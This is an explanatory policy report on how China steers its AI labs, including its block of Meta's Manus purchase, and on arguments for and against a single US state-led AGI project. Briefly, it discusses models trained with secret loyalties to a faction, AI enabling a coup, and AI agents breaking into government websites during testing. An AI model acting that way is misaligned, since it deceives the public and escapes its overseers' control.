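The planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment issued its order on 27 April, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the public statement prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the transaction. The statement was one line long and did not name Meta or explain what the danger was. Quartz notes that Chinese regulators rarely reverse a deal after it has closed, but China's investment review rules,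 in force since 2021, allow them to order the parties to restore the situation before the deal.

Meta and Manus reportedly had several weeks to comply with China's block on the acquisition and return Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. Meta then put a data barrier between the two companies, shut Manus's staff out of its internal systems and told Meta employees to stop using Manus's tools for internal projects. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* adds that Meta told its employees in an internal memo to move existing projects to Meta's systems.

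The law firm O'Melveny (2026) compares undoing the deal to unscrambling eggs. Meta can give back shares and delete code, but its engineers cannot unlearn what they learned from working with Manus for several months. The order was more effective at preventing future work, since Manus's team would no longer improve the product for Meta.

China needed both of its main measures to achieve this. If it had only cancelled the sale, the founders could have resigned and joined Meta, and if it had only kept the founders in China, Meta would still have owned the product and employed the rest of the team. China also had some leverage over Meta, although Meta is American and had bought a Singaporean company, because Chinese advertisers brought it more than $18 billion of revenue in 2024, far more than Manus was worth. A buyer with no business in China might have fought harder.

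The Chinese state did not acquire Manus or its technology. It only prevented a foreign company from having them.

### New limits on investors and relocation

Manus had taken a route that attracted many Chinese founders: develop a product in China, move the company to Singapore, then raise money or sell to Americans. A State Council regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026 makes this harder. It is the first administrative regulation to set out systematic rules for Chinese investment abroad, according to Xie, Huang and colleagues, also of Han Kun.

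The regulation forbids investors to use a foreign investment to transfer technology, services or data whose export China prohibits, or to transfer restricted ones without permission. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that the definition of a transfer includes sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders and training people. A company could therefore break the rule by sending Chinese engineers abroad with knowledge of such technology, even if it sent no files. The American deemed export rule instead restricts what foreign engineers may see in the United States.

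According to EY's *中国对外投资监管整合升级* (2026), the regulation also covers investments by individual residents, makes responsible managers personally liable and links some fines to the size of the investment. It introduces a national security review that can apply to both the original investment and later sales. A company that repeated Manus's move today could face one review when it set up in Singapore and another when it sold itself to Meta. EY noted in July that the government had not yet specified which investments would need review. According to 魏 and 何's *《对外投资管理办法》发布 自12月1日起施行* (2026), the planning agency published new measures in 76 articles in October, due to replace its 2017 rules on 1 December.

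In April China's planning agency also said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly American investment and acquisitions. US rules in force since January 2025 already stop American investors from financing some Chinese AI developers, so founders who want American capital can now face objections from both governments.

### Golden shares, party organisations and intelligence work

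China's golden shares are usually stakes of about 1 per cent that a state-backed fund or company takes in a subsidiary, often with a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Another took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. The best-known stakes are in companies that distribute news and video, where the government's main concern is censorship. They show that officials can get a director onto a private technology company's board very cheaply, but they are poor evidence about who controls DeepSeek's research. Most of the American proposals for public shareholdings aim instead to share out profits.

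The Communist Party also has organisations inside private companies. Its constitution requires one wherever at least three party members work, and company law obliges employers to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major questions. In a private company, the party constitution gives the organisation a more limited role, which includes promoting party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law and leading the trade union. Through a party organisation in an AI lab, officials can get information and make their wishes known. The organisation has no formal power to choose the lab's next training run, but a founder may well be reluctant to ignore its advice.

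The National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further on access by requiring all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of it secret. The law does not mention model weights, and Chinese officials deny that it obliges companies to break other countries' laws. But its language is broad enough to cover a request for weights or users' conversations, and a lab would have little chance of defeating such a request in court. Because of the secrecy duty, the lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence of how often intelligence agencies make these requests.

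### Are Chinese labs already state-run?

An article in the Cairo Review describes the Chinese government's relationship with private AI labs as "state steering", disagreeing with some American analysts who regard the labs as nationalised in all but name. In the article's account, the government builds a "strategic exoskeleton" around the labs. It plans to buy computing services, lease out capacity, evaluate models and connect private developers with state-owned companies, without absorbing the developers.

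The paper supports this view with Chinese policy documents that stress better pay, movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and help for private firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the role of private business. Official documents do not prove what officials do, and the reported travel restrictions discourage movement. Still, a government that intended to run the labs itself would have less reason to promise their employees better pay.

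The Cairo Review's more contentious claim is that there is "no evidence" that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, in contrast to the Pentagon's use of American models and Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency. But the US government has repeatedly alleged such links. In January 2025 it put the Chinese developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist for helping to modernise China's armed forces, which Zhipu disputed. That June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records.

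These allegations are inconclusive, partly because the accuser is China's main rival and has published little of its evidence. The procurement records are also ambiguous, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, and a military supplier can build a product on them without the lab's help or knowledge. There is some evidence, but none made public so far shows the Chinese armed forces directing a leading lab's work.

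The evidence of civilian direction is somewhat better. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs reportedly failed, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. If the report is right, officials influenced an important technical decision at a private lab, but the lab could reverse it when the results were bad.

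A regulatory inquiry in September 2026 suggests that the Chinese state does not closely control the labs. China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report summarised by InternetUA. Anthropic had counted more than 23 million such requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic said the requests contained names, email addresses and company information. The regulator summoned the heads of several leading labs. Labs under daily state management probably would not have sent their users' confidential data to an American company, though state-owned companies also sometimes do things their superiors dislike.

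Private owners hold most of the shares in Chinese labs, and their managers appear to make most technical and commercial decisions, so calling the labs "state-run" is misleading. The government has much more power over certain decisions that could move a lab's value out of the country, such as a sale to a foreign buyer or a senior researcher's trip abroad. It can probably also get access to whatever a lab has if it insists. The Cairo Review similarly concludes that China is further from formally nationalising its labs than many Americans assume, but closer to steering them in practice than the United States is.

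The author expects harsher measures only in exceptional conditions. These include an indispensable lab that resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a war over Taiwan, an American breakthrough while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's, and loss of control over computing capacity. Even then, the author thinks the government would begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions, and would leave the company's name and formal ownership unchanged. The Manus case fits this forecast quite well. The company had already left the country, and the government cancelled its sale but did not expropriate anyone.

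### What the controls may cost China

The most common objection to the travel limits is that they could drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also warns that the restrictions could backfire. They might also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' opinion article *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* advises scientists to remember that going back to China can mean losing the freedom to leave.

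The available data mostly predate the restrictions. According to MacroPolo's tracker of conference authors, the share of top-tier AI researchers working in China rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022. China was evidently getting better at keeping or attracting researchers before it reportedly began to require them to ask permission to travel. But those who leave tend to stay away. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025. If the new limits persuade more students to leave early, few of them may return.

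The immediate loss of talent could be small, judging by DeepSeek's staff. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's published researchers had never studied or worked outside China. People who have built successful careers at home are presumably less likely to emigrate over a travel permit. They may still resent it, and DeepSeek has to compete for recruits with employers whose staff can travel freely.

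The effect on investment is equally hard to measure. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the order has had a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. That is plausible, because a sale to a large American company is one of the main ways a start-up's investors get their money back. Investors who cannot count on such a sale would probably offer less up front. But a fall in American investment would not prove that Beijing caused it, since Washington restricts the same investments. Chinese labs also have other sources of money. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax each raised over $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, although this was before the Manus order.

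Chinese investment abroad totalled $174.4 billion in 2025, up 7.1 per cent, according to figures that EY cites. Researchers can use this total as a baseline for judging the new rules, but it covers every industry, so a few cancelled AI relocations would not be visible in it.

No published data show whether the controls have slowed research. Chinese engineers can still read foreign papers and talk to colleagues online, but they would miss the informal conversations at conferences and foreign laboratories where people pass on tacit knowledge. The Cairo Review gives more weight to the risk of gradual "over-steering", in which reporting duties and official priorities leave engineers less room to experiment. The most concrete example so far is DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's chips, which resulted from official advice about hardware rather than limits on travel and reportedly delayed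 the lab's next model by months.

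## The case for and against a single state-led project

A single state-led project would bring the leading labs' staff, model weights and computing capacity into one programme directed by a government. No government has done this, and the measures governments have used so far all leave the labs competing with one another. A single project would end that competition. Supporters of the idea mostly expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work, to arrive within a few years. They think AGI will be too powerful to leave to companies.

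### Three versions of the idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for a single state-led project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI would soon do something frightening, such as hacking critical systems unaided, and that the US government would then consider whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

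Aschenbrenner thought a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government was more likely than the researchers becoming government employees. The Pentagon would treat the venture much as it treats Boeing. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection has less force now. In mid-2026 The Cairo Review suggested that AI able to improve itself might be less than a year away.

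In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The commission asked Congress for authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, the highest priority a defence order can have, for the things AI developers need.

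The recommendation does not require the labs to merge. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested it, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The government could therefore carry it out through several competing contractors. The commission's priorities have since changed. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In November 2026 its AI proposals concerned security checks on Chinese open-weight models and tighter conditions on chip exports, according to Radio Free Asia. The comparison with the Manhattan Project has moved to the Genesis Mission, which left the labs' models with the labs.

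A third version would have several countries run the project together. The research group Forethought published a proposal with a draft treaty, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, in January 2026. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to develop AGI could grow into something like a world government. If that is a serious possibility, Forethought argues, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

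Forethought also compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the effects of centralising very unclear, but guessed that they would be bad on balance because so much power would end up in one place. That conclusion rests on several arguments, and someone who weighed one of them differently could reach the opposite conclusion.

### Protecting the weights from theft

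Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence made them its main target. In his view, adequate security would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, less freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres, and much of this is beyond a company's means.

Forethought agrees that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project would have more people and buildings for spies to exploit. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several labs. Forethought expects centralising to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to get in and would have a stronger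 motive.

The disagreement is about whether to compare a single project with separate labs as they are or with separate labs that have government help. Suppose three labs each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is 27 per cent, so a single project with a 20 per cent risk would be an improvement. But if government help halved the risk at each lab, the combined risk would fall to 14 per cent, and the same project would be worse.

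The security argument for a merger therefore holds only if the government can protect one project much better than three. Forethought sees no reason in principle to believe this, but says its authors are not security experts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including people who had run hacking campaigns for states, warns that even one project would be hard to secure. A successful theft would also do more damage, because the project would hold every lab's methods.

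### Racing between companies

Labs that fear falling behind have a reason to release models early and skimp on safety work. A merged project would have no American rival to overtake it if its managers delayed a training run. Separate labs would have to agree on a delay, and Aschenbrenner doubts that all of them would keep to it.

Forethought replies that teams inside one project can race too, and that regulation could slow separate labs. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products if customers can identify them.

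Labs have since shown some willingness to slow down without merging. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow its development and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. These measures were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two bills that would have set binding rules.

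The case for a merger is strongest if binding regulation of separate labs is infeasible. Forethought lists this possibility among the ways its own guess could be wrong, and the stalled bills are some evidence for it. But a Congress that cannot pass a safety bill seems even less likely to merge the country's most valuable companies, because a merger would need far more money and legal authority.

### Research without competitors

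A project could train larger models sooner by pooling the labs' chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that pooling alone would make training runs of a given size possible about a year earlier. A well-funded national project could have reached 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> computing operations, 3,000 times the reporting threshold for developers in President Biden's 2023 order, by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. It would have cost a smaller share of national income per year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. The 2027 date is hardly realistic now that 2026 has nearly passed without a project, but pooling could still save time.

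Research needs more than computing capacity, and Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Labs now try different approaches at the same time, whereas a merged project would have to choose among them, and a bad choice would delay everyone. Some staff might also leave. Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb describes slow officials. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get only $6,000 for his early research, and an American committee ignored a British report for months after Britain had concluded that a bomb could be built. Aschenbrenner takes this as a reason to start early, but it also raises doubts about how well officials would choose between research programmes.

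Whether a merger would speed up research depends on which is scarcer, chips or good ideas. People also disagree about whether speed is desirable. Forethought points out that a larger lead over China would give the United States time to pause after reaching human-level AI and before building anything much smarter, when safety work would be especially valuable. But a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

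### How China might respond

China's leading labs are also separate companies, and a merger in the United States would give Beijing a reason to combine them. Forethought thinks China might speed up its own work and try harder to steal American model weights. It might even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American lead could then stay the same or shrink.

According to The Cairo Review, a milder form of this reaction is already under way. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a lab's values override the state's demands. Some American analysts draw a similar conclusion about Chinese labs, so each side can present its own controls as a response to the other's. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected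 comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs, and The Cairo Review argues that such comparisons push both governments towards the controls the comparisons imply.

Kuiken assumed the opposite, that China is moving quickly whatever the United States does. He told his fellow commissioners to expect surprises about how advanced China was, and said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. If he is right about China's effort, an American project would provoke little that China would not have done anyway. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argued that the commission had called for a race on "threadbare evidence".

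The evidence since then is mixed. China restricts its researchers' travel and blocked the sale of Manus, which suggests that it takes the competition seriously. But it has not pooled its labs, and it lets them publish their weights, which would be odd if it were already doing all it could. So China could probably do more, and the provocation argument has some force. The argument would be weaker if a chip shortage kept China from catching up however hard it tried.

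### Public control

Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that a chief executive should not control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, any more than nuclear weapons. A democratic government has courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, he argues, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He is presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failure to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Some on the left agree that the companies should not be in control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs must not be left in charge of it.

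The nuclear comparison does not fully support the case for a single state-led project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning about giving enormous responsibility to individuals. The head of a lab can decide to release a model that other people may use to do great harm. But the US president can also order a nuclear launch alone, even though the weapons are publicly owned, and some members of Congress have tried to limit that power.

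A secret programme would also strain the usual checks on government. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. In 2026, Anthropic's ability to refuse the government's terms and sue was one of the more effective checks. If the head of a government project refused a similar order, the president could probably appoint a replacement.

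Public control does not require a merger either, since Congress could give a regulator power over separate labs. The argument for a single project also depends on events moving too fast for rules. Aschenbrenner believes they will, and imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to decide, on ambiguous data, whether to delay a training run while China races ahead with stolen weights. He is confident that start-ups would handle this worse than a government project, but not that the government project would handle it competently.

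### Power in a few hands

Forethought's main objection is that a merger would remove the people best able to restrain the project. Rival labs have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing at a competitor and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models to compete, which gives the rest of the world access to the technology. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. Because the president's attention is limited, a single project would also probably have closer ties to the White House than each of several would.

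The worst outcome would be a coup. People who try to seize a state normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Their refusal would matter less if AI could do their work. Aschenbrenner uses this reasoning against private labs. He thinks a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. But replacing people with AI would also weaken one of the checks he relies on in government, because a president who could give orders to AI systems would need generals less.

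Someone could also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public but serves one person or faction. Forethought thinks this would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could examine the model.

Supporters of a single project can answer that good design would reduce these dangers. The project could publish its risk assessments, accept a ban on political lobbying, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make development safer if the US government centralises it. Forethought replies that such limits are only policies, which a powerful project could later ignore, whereas competitors restrain one another even when nobody enforces a rule.

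This reply assumes that several labs would stay roughly equal in capability. If one lab automated its own research and pulled far ahead, its rivals would no longer restrain it, and the country would have a private monopoly instead of a public one. Forethought proposes preventing this through outside oversight and mandatory sharing. The leading lab would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

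The authors' guess also reflects how they compare the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that does not do what people intend at under 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought this risk was much higher, and expected a single project to reduce it, could accept everything Forethought says about power and still prefer a single project.

### The 2024 forecasts and what has happened since

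Convergence Analysis, the research group that forecast soft nationalisation in 2024, gave three reasons for expecting gradual control instead of a single project. Officials would worry that a takeover would remove competition and make the country lose its technical lead. The practical and legal difficulties would be unprecedented, partly because some labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion. And the government could meet most of its security aims by less drastic means.

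The group listed 13 sets of measures the government might use. The table compares some of them with what had happened in the United States by early December 2026.

| Measure in the 2024 forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Early access to models | Voluntary testing, and a framework for up to 30 days' access |
| Control over a lab's customers | An 18-day restriction on Fable 5; vetted first users for GPT-5.6 |
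| Joint research and development | The Genesis Mission; custom models for security agencies |
| Shares in labs | An offer from OpenAI, apparently without a deal |
| Limits on researchers' travel | None known, though China has reportedly imposed them |
| Government directors on labs' boards | None known |
| Approval before large training runs | None |
| Full ownership of a lab | None |

The forecast got the general direction right. It also predicted that the US government would not slow AI development without an agreement that included China, and so far the only slowdown has come from the companies' own pledges. But government control has not grown steadily. Trump revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed before adding powers of his own. The forecast was also that the government would draw labs closer, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and the 13 sets include nothing like that decision.

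These results support the predictions only moderately, because the list runs from ordinary contracts to full ownership, so almost anything the government did would have matched part of it. The prediction that full ownership would remain a last resort was riskier. It has held so far, though only about two years have passed.

Aschenbrenner's forecast looks worse at present. The labs have not merged, and Congress has been reluctant to provide even a few hundred million dollars for the Genesis Mission. Baird (2026) writes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that, as of October, Congress and the president were "far from consensus" about the government's role in AI. But Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, and something like the alarming demonstrations he expected has begun. Lau and colleagues report that AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, during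 testing.

The two forecasts overlap more than their wording suggests. A joint venture created through defence contracts would fit both, and their only clear disagreement is over whether the labs would stop competing. The Cairo Review names four things that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos is arguably an early example of such a model. After one more shock, the Convergence forecast could seem to have underestimated the likelihood of much tighter control.

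### Designs short of a full merger

Several designs would give the public more control than it has now without combining everything the labs own. Most proposals don't specify employment or ownership arrangements, so the table lists those that best fit each design.

| Design | Who would employ the researchers | Who would own the model |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs under common security rules | Each lab | Each lab |
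| State-chartered consortium | The consortium for shared work, the labs for the rest | The consortium owns the base model; labs own the versions they build on it |
| Joint international company | The company, or a national firm that manages it | The company or its members, in agreed shares |
| Full national merger | The government or its contractor | The government |

**Common security rules** would change the least. The government would vet staff in sensitive jobs, set standards for storing model weights and help guard data centres. Forethought suggests adding a central body that must approve the training of any significantly more capable model, which would limit racing between labs. Researchers could still change employers, and labs could still sue the government. The Cairo Review argues that an arrangement like the defence industry's suits the American system better than a takeover. Labs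 would stay privately owned, with security clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in a crisis. The main weaknesses are that Congress would probably have to pass a law and that strict vetting could exclude many foreign researchers.

**A state-chartered consortium** has a precedent in Comsat, the satellite company that Congress created in 1962. Communications companies could hold up to half its shares and the public held the rest, while the president appointed three of the 15 directors. For AI, Forethought describes a narrow version in which a central project does only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of building a model. The project would have to give private companies models nearly as good as its best, which the companies would fine-tune and sell access to.

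Having a consortium do the pre-training would end the race to pre-train larger models while letting labs compete on products. But the consortium would need pre-training specialists, whom the labs would least want to lose. If the labs only lent them, the specialists would return with what they had learned about rivals' methods. The labs would also need a licence from the consortium to run their own versions of the model. And they could keep racing in post-training, which now provides much of a model's ability.

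**A joint international company** could resemble Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The partners owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and began with 61 per cent of the votes, so the United States kept control while its allies got a share. An AI company on this model could hire its own researchers or leave hiring to an American company that managed it.

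Shared ownership is less reassuring for model weights than for satellites. If the only copies were in Texas, the US government could seize them or switch them off, even though the other members owned a share. The other members could insist on copies in several countries, but each copy would be another target for thieves. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium company, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in that country's nuclear weapons programme.

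Countries could also cooperate without building a model together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. It would presumably employ inspectors and own no models. Forethought's *Article Series* proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, and allowing useful ones such as forecasting, though the author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. It also proposes a convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for that, given that Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their interim agreement with a permanent one.
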